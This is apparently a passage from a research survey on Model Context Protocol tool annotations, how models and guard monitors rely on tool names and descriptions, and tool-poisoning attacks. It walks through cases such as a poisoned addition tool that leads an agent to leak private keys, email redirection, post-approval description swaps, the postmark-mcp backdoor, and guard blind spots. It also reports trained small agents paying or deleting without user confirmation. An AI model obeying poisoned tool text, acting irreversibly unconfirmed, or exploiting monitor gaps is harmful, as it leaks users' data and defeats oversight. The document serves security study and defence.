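With this compromise, the problem becomes deciding which servers to trust. According to the project's blog, most clients trust every server the user has installed. So when someone installs a server for one useful function, these clients also trust the hints on all its other tools.

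Trusting the author also leaves a large part of the problem unsolved, because it protects against lies but not mistakes. Programmers who maintain a company's internal server have no motive to lie, but they can add a write to a function and forget to update the hint, just as they forget to update the description. Spahr-Summers's question therefore still applies, in a milder form, when the programmers are honest, since a client can know who wrote a hint without knowing whether it is still right.

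### Hints and contracts

The maintainers defend hints largely by pointing to ways of combining them with other information. A company that runs its own servers behind a login can base its policy on their hints, while treating hints from a server found on the internet as information at best. The maintainers call this graduated trust, and concede that few products offer it yet. Hints can also be one input to a *policy engine*, a program that applies an organisation's rules to each call. The engine might require approval for destructive tools and block open-world tools once a session has read private data. If it also checks hints against other signals, a false hint won't necessarily determine whether it allows a call.

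A server can declare a tool read-only even if the tool deletes files. A hint also doesn't help a model resist malicious instructions in a web page or a calendar entry. And each hint describes only one tool, but the danger often depends on which other tools the agent has. For example, `search_emails` is fairly harmless unless the same agent can also post to the internet.

They use these limits to distinguish hints from contracts: "Hints inform decisions; contracts enforce them." If a declaration is useful only when it's true, its proposer is asking for a contract, which belongs in the systems that grant permissions, carry messages or run the code. For example, an operator needs network controls or a sandbox to guarantee that a tool can't send data out.

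`readOnlyHint` fits this scheme badly. The maintainers say that annotations are most commonly used to drive confirmation prompts, and that skipping a confirmation makes sense only if one believes the hint. The most common use therefore depends on the hint being true, which by their own test calls for a contract. An occasional wrong hint may do little damage at a well-run company, where permissions and a sandbox restrict the tool anyway, but it matters much more to someone whose only safeguard is the confirmation prompt.

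### How clients use the hints

*MCP Tool Annotations* (Dumbris, 2026) describes how several products used `readOnlyHint` in March 2026. Dumbris has an interest in wider use of the hints, having promoted a proxy, a program that runs between agents and servers and applies rules based on them.

| Product | Tool marked read-only | Tool without the hint | Result of a false read-only hint |
|---|---|---|---|
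| VS Code Copilot | Runs without a prompt | The user must confirm | A change that nobody approved |
| ChatGPT, developer mode | "READ" badge | "WRITE" badge | A misleading badge |
| Claude Code | Runs alongside other calls | Runs by itself | Changes that may collide |
| GitHub's MCP server, read-only mode | Stays available | Disappears from the list | A writing tool in a read-only set |

In Claude Code, Anthropic's coding agent, the read-only hint affects scheduling. Calls to read-only tools run concurrently, at roughly double the rate, while other calls run one at a time so that their changes don't conflict. If two tools falsely marked as read-only both rewrite the same file, one may overwrite the other's changes. This can happen without an attacker, and even if the user approves both calls.

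GitHub's case is different because GitHub both writes the hints and filters tools by them. Its read-only mode avoids most of the trust problem, though GitHub could still mislabel a tool by mistake. About 17 percent of users turn the mode on, according to Sam Morrow of GitHub.

Codex CLI, OpenAI's command-line coding agent, uses three of the hints. Vaughan wrote in April 2026 that Codex may automatically approve a tool marked read-only under its more permissive settings. It always requires approval for a tool marked destructive, even if the server also marks that tool read-only. An open-world hint can lead to further scrutiny.

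Codex users can also switch off all destructive or all open-world tools of a connected app. Codex then blocks those tools without prompting the user, but it still relies on their labels to identify them. Vaughan warns that if a tool writes data but its author marks it as read-only and leaves out the destructive hint, the tool runs despite the block.

A further option, "Allow and remember", lets the user approve a tool from a connected app for the rest of the session. Codex stores the approval under the names of the server, connector and tool, without the arguments. For a tool like `execute_sql`, approving one harmless query could therefore let a later, harmful one run without the user being asked.

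Not every client respects the cautious defaults. Dumbris quotes a draft of the maintainers' blog post in which they wrote that many clients "don't actually follow the worst-case presumption" when hints are missing. In the published post, they wrote more mildly that clients vary in how strictly they honour the defaults. If a client treats tools without hints as harmless, an author can avoid warnings by leaving the hints out. Honestly setting `destructiveHint: true` then only makes a tool more cumbersome to use than competing tools that omit the hint.

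Support is uneven partly because users disagree. Developers of highly autonomous agents see confirmations as friction and rely on sandboxes, while large companies want more hints than MCP offers. Dumbris also describes a vicious circle in which server authors don't write hints because most clients ignore them, and client developers don't build features on hints because most servers lack them. Even MCP's own demonstration server had annotations on only one of its 18 tools until May 2026, when the project accepted a change by olaservo (2026), *feat(everything): add tool-level annotations to get-annotated-message*, that added all four hints to every tool.

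### A census of declared hints

In *When Tool Calls Succeed but Workflows Fail*, Trofimov and Novikov (2026) counted how often servers supply hints, as part of a wider study of what agents can learn about the effects of their calls. On 27 July 2026 they downloaded the official MCP registry, which listed 18,688 distinct servers. They left out about half because these had no internet address and would have had to be installed, then requested the tool list from each of the other 9,234. Of these, 4,838 returned at least one tool, and nearly all the rest failed to connect. This gave them 98,291 tools, with a median of 11 per server.

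One publisher, Pipeworx, raises the overall share of tools that set these hints. It supplied 45.0 percent of the tools and set all four hints on every one. Across all the tools, 74.0 percent set at least one hint and 61.7 percent set all four. Without Pipeworx, those shares fall to 52.8 percent and 30.3 percent.

Pipeworx also appears to fill in the hints from a template. Each of the four hints can be true, false or missing, so there are 81 possible combinations. In the whole collection, 39.9 percent of tools have the same one (read-only, non-destructive, idempotent and open-world), compared with only 7.3 percent of tools from other publishers. These figures imply that about four in five Pipeworx tools have this combination. The hints may be accurate if those tools all look things up on the web, but as Trofimov and Novikov point out, the presence of a hint is little evidence that anyone chose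 it for that tool.

The destructive hint was the least informative. Servers set it on 65.8 percent of tools, but mostly on tools they also marked read-only, where it has no meaning. Only 12.9 percent of tools had a destructive hint that applied, and 3.1 percent declared a destructive operation. Without Pipeworx, these two figures are 11.7 and 3.2 percent.

The defaults make far more tools count as destructive. Among the tools from other publishers, 47.2 percent had no hints at all, and a client that follows the specification must assume that each of these may be destructive. Together with the 3.2 percent that are declared destructive, they make up at least half of the tools from other publishers. A user of such a client would constantly see warnings, mostly for tools that nobody had declared destructive. This probably explains some of the temptation to ignore the defaults.

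The census covers only servers that anyone can reach over the internet. Servers running on the user's own machine, where a destructive tool can reach the user's files, may have quite different hints. The researchers also connected without logging in, and MCP lets a server list different tools for different credentials, so they may have missed tools that only registered users see.

The census measures what servers declare. Trofimov and Novikov didn't call any of the tools or read their code, so the 3.1 percent is not an estimate of how many tools actually destroy things. They note that finding the gap between declarations and behaviour would require analysing the implementations. Shi and colleagues did analyse implementations, but they compared the code with names, schemas and descriptions, not with the hints. Their rate of one mismatch in ten therefore doesn't apply to `readOnlyHint`, which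 appears to have no published error rate even though products already rely on it to skip confirmations.

### Proposals for further hints

Much of the pressure for new hints comes from an argument the software developer Simon Willison made in June 2025. He warned that an agent can be used to steal data if it has access to private data, exposure to untrusted content and a way to communicate with the outside, a combination he called the "lethal trifecta". For example, the agent could read a malicious instruction in an email, fetch a private file and send it to the attacker. Researchers have demonstrated such an attack with a calendar entry, an MCP calendar server and a tool that runs code on the user's machine.

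The present hints describe these abilities badly. None of them declares that a tool reads private data, and `openWorldHint` doesn't distinguish between bringing in strangers' text and sending data out. Dumbris describes three proposed additions:

- `sensitiveHint` would mark tools that access or return sensitive data, such as passwords or financial records.
- `egressHint` would mark tools that can send data out, like the PDF converter.
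- `reversibleHint` would separate moving a file to the trash from erasing it. It could also mark a sent email as irreversible, which `destructiveHint` can't do because an email only adds something.

The most developed proposal, SEP-1913, comes from GitHub and OpenAI and would put marks on the results of calls as well as on tools. A discussion thread on a related proposal, SEP-1862, lists marks for sensitive, private, open-world and malicious content, which a server could attach to individual search results. Under SEP-1913, a session's sensitivity level can rise but never fall. If an agent reads a salary file and then twenty harmless web pages, the client would still treat the session as sensitive when the agent tries to send an email.

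This would fix one weakness of the present hints, which is that they describe each tool in isolation. It would not help with false declarations, because the server still supplies the marks and can leave them off.

The maintainers are wary of adding fields without a clear use. The maintainer Jonathan Hefner objected to an early draft of another proposal, for a comprehensive set of annotations, saying it was unclear how they would change a client's behaviour. The maintainers suggest that organisations first try new hints in `_meta`, a part of the label for private additions, and return with evidence from actual use. But ordinary clients ignore private fields they don't recognise.

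In April 2026 the project set up an interest group to consider the proposals together. Model Context Protocol's *Tool Annotations Charter* put four drafts, including SEP-1913, on the group's agenda and lets it make recommendations but not binding decisions. That month, an experimental Python kit for SEP-1913 that kapil8811 had submitted to the group's repository was still waiting for acceptance. The July revision of the standard adopted none of the proposed hints. As of late November 2026, none of the proposals was in the project's index of accepted and final proposals, so the standard still had only the four hints it introduced in March 2025.

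## How far models and monitors go by the label

A wrong name, description or hint does harm only if a model or monitor acts on it. Researchers can measure how much a model relies on a tool's label by changing the label but not the tool's code. Any change in the model's behaviour then comes from the new wording.

### Choosing between tools that do the same job

In an early experiment of this kind, published in May 2025 as *Gaming Tool Preferences in Agentic LLMs*, Faghih, Wang and colleagues edited one tool's description and offered the tool to models alongside competing tools. Adding one sentence raised the tool's use more than sevenfold, and a combination of edits raised it more than elevenfold. The order in which the tools appeared also affected their use. The models included GPT-4.1 and Qwen2.5-7B, which are several generations old, so the exact multiples are mostly of historical interest.

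Descriptions seem to influence a model's choice of tool more than names do. *BiasBusters* (2025), a study of how models choose among equivalent tools, reports that corrupting descriptions shifted the choice further and more predictably than altering names. In one group of tools, swapping the descriptions of the most and least popular ones reversed how often models picked them. In other groups, tampering with descriptions had little effect or only changed how the choices were spread across the tools. Some preferences persisted even when the models saw only names and argument lists, and the researchers could not explain them.

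Wang, Li and colleagues (2026), in *From Docs to Descriptions*, tested the effect of descriptions alone by replacing each tool's name with a random identifier. They kept the code of ten types of MCP server fixed, wrote good and poor descriptions for each, and sent 1,000 requests to the model gpt-4o-mini. It selected tools with a clear account of their function 17.8 percent of the time, compared with 6.2 percent for tools without one. Accurate descriptions had a similar advantage (15.9 against 7.1 percent). Completeness, which includes disclosing side effects, made a smaller difference (14.3 against 8.4 percent), and conciseness made hardly any.

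The model never saw the code, so it could not tell which descriptions were accurate. The result for accuracy probably came from another feature of the accurate descriptions, such as more precise wording about the arguments. An equally precise false description might have worked just as well.

*MCPXKIT* (Guo, Liu and colleagues, 2025) tested complete MCP agents with rival tools whose descriptions made claims about competing tools. When a rival's description said the original tool was deprecated, the agent accepted the claim in 8 to 10 of 10 runs, depending on the tool. When the description only said the rival was the best option, the agent accepted the claim in 5 to 9 of 10 runs. With so few runs, eight successes in ten are compatible with a true rate anywhere from about 45 to 97 percent. Still, the agents clearly accepted a tool's claims about other tools as well as about itself, which attackers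 can exploit.

Some evidence also comes from models' internal activity. *Tool Calling is Linearly Readable and Steerable in Language Models* (2026) identifies directions in that activity that correspond to particular tools. When the researchers shuffled readable names across functions, in five of seven cases the direction matched the name printed in the tool list rather than the name a reader would expect for that function. This is partly to be expected, because a model has to write a tool's printed name to call it.

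### A test on agents from 2026

*Weighing the Envelope* (November 2026) tested a label that is supposed to protect the agent. Agents had a malicious tool and a benign one, both relevant to the task, and a command shell they could use to do the same work. Three agent programs ran on each of three models, from DeepSeek, GLM and MiniMax. The researchers compared 180 unlabeled runs to 180 that had a strong defensive label on the tool side. Without the label, the agents usually called both tools.

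| | Without the label | With the label |
|---|---|---|
| Runs that called the malicious tool | 82.2% | 2.2% |
| Runs that called the benign tool | 82.8% | 38.3% |
| Runs that called neither | 30 of 180 | 111 of 180 |
| Tasks completed | 100% | 96.1% |

This was an excellent defence against the malicious tool, but the agents also stopped using the benign tool in more than half of the runs that had previously called it, and mostly used the shell instead. They had become wary of tools in general. The completion rate doesn't reflect this because the agents could still finish the task with the shell. A real agent may have no such substitute, and because a shell can do so much, using it in place of a suspect tool isn't obviously safer.

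The label's effect also depended on both the model and the program around it. With DeepSeek, all three programs almost entirely stopped using both tools. With MiniMax, two of the three used the benign tool in every run and the malicious one in only a few, so the label did help some agents choose correctly.

### What better descriptions achieve

If models rely on tool descriptions, better descriptions should improve their work. In *Model Context Protocol (MCP) Tool Descriptions Are Smelly!*, Hasan, Li and colleagues (2026) had three models grade the descriptions of 856 tools from 103 MCP servers, and found at least one defect in 97.1 percent. The most common defect was not stating the tool's limitations (89.8 percent), and 56 percent did not state the tool's purpose clearly. PayPal's tool for creating invoices, for example, had the description "Creates PayPal Invoice Link." These are defects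 of clarity and completeness, so we can infer little from the figures about how many descriptions are false.

The researchers then had a model rewrite the descriptions and tested the new versions on MCP-Universe, a benchmark of 231 tasks. The median gain in success rate across four models was 5.85 percentage points. Of the 24 combinations of model and type of task, 13 improved and 4 got worse. Qwen3-Coder's success rate rose from 40 to 72.5 percent on financial tasks, while GLM-4.5's fell from 27.3 to 18.2 percent on web searches. The median number of steps per task rose by 67 percent, which makes the agents slower and more expensive.

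Most of these comparisons are weaker than they look because, for three of the four models, Hasan and colleagues took the results with the original descriptions from an earlier paper instead of running them again. They also replaced the search server, so GLM-4.5's decline on web searches may have nothing to do with descriptions. They ran both versions only for the smallest model, Qwen3-Next-80B, and gave it a shorter rewrite covering only purpose, guidelines and limitations because the full text would have overloaded its context. Its success rate rose from 15.6 to 21.2 percent, and its average number of steps fell from 9.5 to 7.0. The cleanest comparison in the study therefore supports the gain in success but not the extra steps.

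The larger models didn't always do better with longer descriptions either. GPT-4.1 solved 57.5 percent of the financial tasks with the full rewrite and 67.5 percent with only the purpose and guidelines. The guidelines for a tool that fetches share prices included the useful tip of setting the end date one day later than expected. The limitations section, which a model had also written, mentioned an unresolved contradiction and probably confused the agent.

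A good description can lead agents to choose a developer's tool more often. Wang and colleagues assembled ten groups of five real servers with equivalent functions and improved the description of one server in each group. The model chose the server with the improved description 72 percent of the time on average, ranging from 65 percent for location services to 81 percent for file systems. The researchers compare this with the 20 percent expected from random choice. But they don't report how often the model chose the same servers before the rewrite, so it's unclear how much the rewrite itself contributed.

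Neither study measured whether agents with better descriptions caused fewer unwanted changes, such as deletions, which can happen even when an agent completes its task.

### EffectWorld and the habit of asking first

Kovalenko and Redchych (2026), in *Small Agents Should Know What Their Tools Do*, did count unwanted changes. They built EffectWorld, a simulated office in which an agent has 18 tools for contacts, a calendar, email and a task list. Every tool has a declared effect. A *pure* tool only computes something from its arguments, a *read* tool retrieves data, a *write* tool makes a change that the user can correct later, and a *destructive* tool, in the wider sense of the word, does something irreversible, such as sending an email. Each declaration also specifies whether the tool is idempotent and which resources it reads and writes.

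With these declarations, a program can check an agent's conduct without a human or a model as judge. This *verifier* replays the recorded calls on a fresh copy of the office and applies three rules:

- The user must have confirmed every destructive call beforehand.
- The agent must not repeat a write that isn't idempotent.
- The agent must read the relevant data before changing it.

The verifier also compares the final state with the task's goal and fails a run that changed anything unrelated. A scripted user answers the agent's questions and confirms its proposals.

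The three rules depend on the declarations being true. They are true in a world whose makers wrote both the tools and the declarations, but they may not be for real MCP tools.

Kovalenko and Redchych first tested Qwen3-4B, a small open model, without extra training. They instructed it to confirm with the user before any irreversible action, but showed it only the tools' ordinary names, descriptions and argument lists, not their declared effects. In 498 tasks, it made 94 irreversible calls, such as deletions and sent emails, that the user had not confirmed. It asked for confirmation before about two thirds of all deletions but rarely before sending email. In 10 percent of tasks, it changed something unrelated to the task.

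They then trained the model on examples of correct conduct in the office, mixed with public examples of tool use. Success on new office tasks rose from 53 to 99 percent, and the unconfirmed calls disappeared. Anyone who tested the model only in the office would have concluded that it had learned to ask before doing something irreversible.

The researchers next moved the trained model to an online shop with 17 tools it had never seen. The rules were the same, but the irreversible actions were now paying, cancelling and refunding. The trained model completed more tasks than the untrained one (83 percent against 74), but it also made more irreversible calls without confirmation (24 against 7 in 547 tasks). In the 28 tasks that involved buying an item, the versions trained this way paid without asking in 13 to 19. In one conversation, the user objected to the wording of the answer, and the model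 paid again.

Kovalenko and Redchych conclude that the model had learned to ask for confirmation based on the names of the office tools. To break that link, they trained another version with each tool's effect and idempotence written into its description, in the style of MCP's hints. They also renamed the office tools in a third of the office examples. Unconfirmed calls in the shop fell only from 24 to 19, a difference that could be due to chance. The share of purchases made after a confirmation rose from 32 to 50 percent. The untrained model still made the fewest unconfirmed calls of the three, with 7.

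Their explanation is plausible, but the experiment doesn't isolate the effect of names. The shop also had different arguments, kinds of data and tasks. The revised training changed both the names and the descriptions, so either could have caused the small improvement. The researchers did not show the hints to the untrained model, so the disappointing result applies only to training with hints. A model that already asks fairly reliably might make better use of them.

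Kovalenko and Redchych cite Hammer, a set of models whose developers found that training made models rely too heavily on naming conventions. The developers then masked the function names during training so that the models had to learn from the rest of the label.

The same pattern appeared in three other small models. Before training, they made 1, 2 and 2 unconfirmed irreversible calls in the shop. After training, they made 45, 6 and 39. The untrained models look better than they should in this comparison, because they completed only 8 to 14 percent of the shop tasks and may seldom have reached the point of paying. No model in the study had more than four billion parameters, so the results don't show how today's leading models would behave.

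Other training can easily disturb this habit. One version of Qwen3-4B learned to decline when the available tools looked relevant but could not do what the user wanted. It became much better at deciding when to decline, but its unconfirmed calls in the shop rose to 64. The researchers suggest that training the model to choose more sharply between calling and declining had weakened the intermediate step of asking the user.

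### What monitors are shown

A monitor could in principle catch what the agent misses, but only if it has information the agent lacks. Automated monitors are often *guard models*, separate models that assess an agent's text or calls and can block them. Other models judge the *transcript*, the record of a run, after the run ends.

| Monitor | What it receives |
|---|---|
| A user at an approval prompt | The tool's name or title and the arguments, if the host follows MCP's advice |
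| Llama Guard, WildGuard and Qwen3Guard | A prompt or a response |
| A guard that checks each call, such as TS-Guard | The user's request, the conversation so far, the proposed call and the tool definitions |
| A guard that checks whole runs, such as AgentDoG | The sequence of messages, calls and results |
| A model that judges transcripts | The same kind of record, after the run |

None of these inputs includes the tool's code or an independent record of what it changed. *Agent Safety From Within* (2026) describes a monitor that bases its safety score on a model's internal states instead of a guard's written verdict. Such a monitor may reveal more about what the model has recognised as harmful, but it still can't detect an effect that appears nowhere in the model's input.

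Another weakness of the approval prompt is that it may never appear. Guo and colleagues found that an MCP agent could read, copy, create and modify configuration files without asking the user, but needed confirmation to delete a file or run code. Yet changing a configuration file can redirect a program to an attacker's server, which may be as harmful as a deletion. In these experiments, Guo and colleagues didn't measure whether people notice a mislabelled call when the prompt does appear.

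Judges that read transcripts after a run have the same blind spot. *trajectory-judge* (2026) tests such judges by planting faults in the runs of a scripted agent, and records whether the judge's input contains any trace of each fault. Without that record, a judge can get credit for detecting faults it could not have seen. For example, `query_user_profile` silently updates `last_access`. A judge that flags a run calling this tool may be right, but the transcript contains no sign of the update, so the judge must have flagged the run for some other reason.

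### The same action in different words

*ToolRosetta* (Demirkiran and Ernstberger, 2026) comes closest to testing whether a guard's verdict changes when an action is worded differently but has the same effect. It uses recorded steps from two agent benchmarks, AgentDojo and AgentHarm, in which each proposed action had already been judged safe or unsafe. A program rewrote each action as a line of Python or as a shell command. A hotel reservation, for instance, became `reserve_hotel(hotel=...)` or the equivalent command. The program then converted each version back to confirm that the tool and arguments had not changed.

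The eleven guards differed sharply. Gemini 3.8 Flash changed none of its verdicts on the AgentDojo steps, and the leading general models' error rates moved by at most 3.4 percentage points. But for four of the five guards built specifically for agents, the share of harmless actions they blocked (the false-positive rate) rose by 21 to 47 points when the actions appeared as shell commands. AgentDoG's rate rose from 63 percent to about 93 percent. The fifth, StepGuard, hardly changed.

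TS-Guard's two error rates moved in opposite directions when the tools were shell commands. It blocked 29 percent of the harmless AgentDojo actions, up from 7.8 percent, but caught about 95 percent of the harmful ones, up from 88. If an agent made 1,000 calls, 10 of them harmful, TS-Guard would block about 77 harmless calls and catch about 9 harmful ones in the original form. In the shell form, it would block about 287 harmless calls and catch between 9 and 10 harmful ones. A user would probably switch the guard off after 210 more interruptions with less than one more harmful call caught.

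*Trust No Tool* (2026) points out that a defence can look safe by rejecting most harmless actions, or useful by accepting nearly everything. A study that reports only how often a defence blocks harmless actions, or only how often it allows harmful ones, can't show whether the defence is good or just very lenient or very strict.

Guards also rely on the agent's explanation. When Demirkiran and Ernstberger deleted the reasoning the agent wrote before its call, AgentDoG blocked 11.9 points more of the harmless AgentDojo actions. Claude Sonnet 5 blocked 3.2 points fewer, because the reasoning had repeated malicious instructions that the agent had encountered. If a false label leads an agent to believe that a tool only looks things up, the agent will presumably write that it is about to look something up. The guard then receives the same mistake in both the label and the explanation, and may treat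 the explanation as independent support for the label.

Demirkiran and Ernstberger fixed the problem with formats with a forty-line parser that converts the Python or shell version back into the form the guard expects. The guard then returns its original verdict. But they kept each tool's name in every version they tested with this parser, so their experiment doesn't show what a guard would do if the name or description were false.

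Two studies of guards' mistakes suggest that guards rely heavily on tool names. *StepGuard* (2026) analyses all 575 errors that its guard made on a set of benchmarks. Of the 307 harmless actions that the guard wrongly flagged, 43.6 percent were legitimate uses of sensitive tools. The researchers think the guard can focus too much on which tool is involved and too little on what the agent does with it. Of the 268 harmful actions that it missed, 17.5 percent involved a misunderstanding of what the tool does. The researchers sorted the errors by hand and did not change any tool names or descriptions, so the analysis gives a reason to suspect that the guard relies on names but does not measure that reliance.

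*ToolSafe* (2026), the study that introduced TS-Guard, found that most other guards were poor at identifying explicitly harmful tools, apparently because they could not infer the harm from the descriptions. So a guard can miss a harmful tool even when the label indicates the harm. Many guards also blocked harmless calls if a malicious instruction appeared earlier in the conversation. A guard's verdict evidently depends on more than the label, and the label's influence may vary considerably between guards.

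### An experiment that would settle it

No published experiment appears to have shown monitors the same call, with the same effect, under different tool names or descriptions. Such an experiment would not be difficult to run. Suppose a user asks an agent to look up a customer. A researcher writes two versions of a tool that take the same argument and return the same answer, but one also deletes the customer's record. The researcher then presents each version under two labels, one describing a lookup and the other a deletion.

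| Label | What the code does | Right decision | Decision of a monitor that follows the label |
|---|---|---|---|
| Lookup | Looks up | Allow | Allow |
| Lookup | Looks up and deletes | Block | Allow, so a harmful call passes |
| Deletion | Looks up | Allow | Block, so a harmless call fails |
| Deletion | Looks up and deletes | Block | Block |

A monitor that decides before the call receives identical information in the first two rows, so apart from random variation it has to make the same decision in both. The useful measurement is how much its decision changes with the label:

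reliance on the label = P(block | deletion label) − P(block | lookup label),

with the code, request and arguments held fixed. A value near 1 would mean that the label determines the verdict. A value near 0 would mean that the monitor decides on other grounds, which could be as crude as blocking everything, so the researcher would have to report both errors as well.

Names and descriptions need separate tests. The researcher could replace names with random identifiers, as Wang and colleagues did, and also pair harmless names with alarming descriptions and alarming names with harmless descriptions. Swapping in synonyms, such as "fetch" for "get", would show how much verdicts vary with wording alone. If the agent also has to choose among several tools, the researcher should vary their order, because position affects which tool a model picks. *Which Metadata Matters for LLM Tool Selection in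 MCP?* (2026) balances the positions and estimates their effect separately.

When testing monitors that judge transcripts, the researcher would also vary whether the tool's output shows any sign of the deletion. A last condition would give the monitor a false label along with either the tool's code or a reliable record of what the call changed. This would test whether a monitor with better evidence overrules the label, which operators need to know if they pay for that evidence.

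EffectWorld would be a convenient place to do this because it can already execute calls and compare the resulting states, though someone would have to add false declarations. Detecting a rise in blocking from 20 to 30 percent by the usual statistical standards takes about 290 calls under each label, fewer than the 1,220 steps that Demirkiran and Ernstberger took from AgentDojo alone.

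## Poisoned descriptions and tools that change after approval

Because models rely on tool names and descriptions, an attacker can use them to give a model instructions. This attack is called *tool poisoning*, a term from Invariant Labs' *MCP Security Notification* (2025). Invariant Labs, which builds security software for agents, demonstrated it in April 2025 on Cursor, a popular code editor with a built-in agent.

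### An addition tool that asks for private files

The researchers wrote an MCP server with a tool that adds two numbers. Besides the numbers, the tool takes a piece of text as a "side note". The attack then went as follows:

1. Cursor connected to the server and loaded the tool's label into the model's context.
2. The description began by stating, truthfully, that the tool adds two numbers. It then told the model to read two private files first and pass their contents along in the side note, without telling the user. One file held credentials for the user's other MCP servers, and the other was a private key for logging in to remote machines.
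3. The user asked for a sum.
4. The model read the files and wrote a call that contained the two numbers and the files' contents.
5. Cursor asked the user to confirm the call but showed only a simplified summary. Even the expanded view left out the private key.
6. The server received everything in the call and returned the correct sum.

The tool's code is a single line that adds the numbers and changes nothing, so comparing the description with the code would reveal very little. The description includes a false claim that the tool won't work without the side note, but it is mainly an instruction. The data leaves because the model puts it into the call. A monitor that reads the full arguments could notice a private key in a request to add two numbers, but a user who sees only Cursor's summary could not.

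A poisoned description can do harm even if nobody calls the tool. Trail of Bits' *Jumping the line*, also from April 2025, points out that the text reaches the model as soon as the host connects to the server, before there is any call to approve. In the security firm's example, a description told the model to add a certain prefix to every shell command. The prefix gave everyone on the machine access to the user's home directory. Claude Desktop and the other applications tested followed the instruction when they used other tools. A user could still reject such a command, but Trail of Bits argues that people often ask an assistant for help with things they don't know well, so they would struggle to spot a harmful addition.

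### What an attacker can change

Attacks of this kind differ in what the attacker alters, and therefore in what a defender has to check.

| Variant | Does the label match the code? | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Instruction in a description | Mostly | The addition tool |
| Instruction about another server's tool | Mostly, for its own code | An addition tool that redirects email |
| Label changed after approval | Either way | Microsoft's invoice scenario |
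| Code changed behind the same label | No longer | postmark-mcp |
| Two tools with one name | Possibly for both, but the host runs the wrong one | Cursor |

A tool's description can also change how an agent uses another server's tool. In a second experiment, Invariant Labs connected Cursor to a trusted server that sends email and a malicious one that adds numbers. The addition tool's description included the false claim that all email had to go to a certain address for technical reasons. The agent sent email to that address, which was the attacker's, even when the user had named a different recipient. The agent never called the addition tool, so the session record shows only a call to the trusted email tool with the wrong address.

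Many hosts ask the user to approve a server once. The server can later return a different description under the same tool name, a trick often called a *rug pull*. Rashidi (2026), in *Unicode TAG-Block Concealment of Tool-Metadata Payloads in the Model Context Protocol*, tested this with a working client and server, and the new description reached the model without a new approval. MCP lets a server announce that its tools have changed, but the announcement only prompts the client to fetch the new list. The protocol lets the host decide whether to ask the user for approval again.

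Microsoft's incident response team described such an attack in June 2026. A finance team's agent helps analysts with supplier invoices and uses a tool from an outside company that checks bank details. The team approves the tool without a separate security review. Later, a developer at the company changes the tool's description but keeps its name and the summary that users see. The new description contains an instruction for the agent to collect the last thirty unpaid invoices and attach a summary of them to its next request. When an analyst asks a routine question about a supplier, the agent sends the invoice data along with the bank details, and the analyst gets a normal answer.

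This is a constructed example. Microsoft presents it as a walk-through of an attack pattern and names no victim. Microsoft writes that attackers used such techniques against a growing range of company agents in 2026, but it gives no cases or counts and recommends its own security products throughout the post. The scenario still shows how little there is to notice, because the analyst is allowed to see the invoices, the company has approved the tool, and the agent sends data to a server it contacts every day.

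**Code changed behind the same label.** The term *rug pull* covers several events. *MCP-38* (2026), a catalogue of threats to MCP systems, lists a swapped description, a server address that now leads to an attacker, a backdoor in the code, and a malicious update to a library that the server uses. The last three can happen without changing the label.

**Two tools with one name.** MCP allows two servers to offer tools called `send_email`. Cursor added the server's name to each so the model could tell them apart. *A First Look at the Security Issues in the Model Context Protocol* (Li and Gao, 2025) compared the model's choices with the tools Cursor ran, and found that Cursor ignored the added name and always ran whichever tool came first in its list, which followed the order of the user's configuration file. Even with accurate labels, the model could choose the correct tool and still have its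 email sent through the other server. A monitor that saw only the model's output would miss the switch.

Of the four hosts tested in 2025, only Cursor showed this fault. It doesn't require an attacker, since two honest email servers would collide in the same way. None of the four checked whether a tool the model requested was still on the current list, so all four also tried to call tools the user had removed.

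### The postmark-mcp case

The best-documented real attack changed a tool's code without changing its label. Postmark, an email-sending service for companies, keeps an official MCP server on the code-sharing site GitHub. In September 2025, somebody copied that code and published it as `postmark-mcp` on npm, the main public collection of JavaScript packages. Postmark says it had no involvement and had not published its MCP server on npm before the incident. Starting with version 1.0.16, the npm package secretly copied outgoing emails to the publisher's own address. OSV's *MAL-2025-47604* (2025), an entry in a public vulnerability database, confirms the version number.

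Snyk's *Malicious MCP Server on npm postmark-mcp Harvests Emails* (2025) reproduces the code of version 1.0.18. The only notable change from the last clean version is one added line that blind-copies emails to a fixed address. The tool `sendEmail` has no description, only a name and short notes on its arguments. The address is inside the function, so it doesn't appear in the name, the notes, or the model's call. The result also omits it, listing only the recipient that the model chose. The program reports its version to clients as 1.0.0, so comparing reported versions would have shown no change.

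Koi, the security company that discovered the backdoor, wrote that the package copied every email, but in the code Snyk published, a second tool for sending emails from templates doesn't add the hidden copy. Koi also estimated that about 300 organisations were sending the attacker 3,000 to 15,000 emails a day, based on 1,500 downloads a week and a guess that a fifth were in active use. The Hacker News (2025) reports 1,643 downloads in total, and nobody has published a count of stolen emails.

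According to Snyk's timeline, the package was clean for two days at most, since its first version appeared on 15 September and version 1.0.18 on 17 September. The case is still known as a slow betrayal of trust because fifteen clean versions came before the malicious one. The publisher has since deleted the package from npm, but copies already installed still work and still contain the hidden address.

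### How often models obeyed in 2025

Wang, Gao and colleagues (2025) made the first large measurement of tool poisoning in *MCPTox*. They took 45 real MCP servers with 353 tools, added a poisoned tool to the list and gave the model a harmless request. An attack succeeded if the model followed the attacker's instruction by writing a call to one of the *legitimate* tools. The paper gives a total of 1,348 test cases, but its breakdown by type adds up to 1,497.

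Across 20 model settings, the attacks succeeded 36.5 percent of the time on average. The rate was highest for OpenAI's o1-mini, at 72.8 percent. Models very rarely recognised the attack. Claude 3.7 Sonnet had the highest refusal rate, at less than 3 percent. Instructions to alter an argument, such as the recipient of an email the user wanted to send, succeeded more often (46.7 percent) than instructions to make an extra call (26.7 or 36.7 percent, depending on the trigger), probably because an altered argument looks more like the user's own request.

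These rates leave out some successful manipulation. Wang and colleagues counted an attack as a failure if the model called the poisoned tool directly, because the attacker was supposed to stay hidden. Such calls made up 18.9 percent of the failures they analysed. On the other hand, the benchmark records which calls the model wrote, not whether any data got out.

*MCP-ITP* (Li, Wang and colleagues, 2026) later automated the writing of poisoned descriptions. One model repeatedly rewrites a description, while a second tests whether it works and a third tries to detect it. The tests used 548 MCPTox cases in which the poisoned tool is never meant to run. The success rate rose by more than 10 percentage points in 8 of 12 model settings, and reached 84.2 percent with GPT-3.5-turbo, compared with 48.2 percent for the handwritten versions.

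That headline result needs some caution. In the original MCPTox results, GPT-3.5-turbo followed only 1.2 percent of the handwritten cases of this type, which is hard to reconcile with 48.2 percent. For most of the other models, the two papers' figures are close. The general finding doesn't depend on GPT-3.5-turbo, since o1-mini's rate rose from 59.5 to 82.9 percent. But DeepSeek-R1's rate barely changed (66.0 to 66.7 percent), and the researchers ran each setting only once.

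### Results for models from 2026

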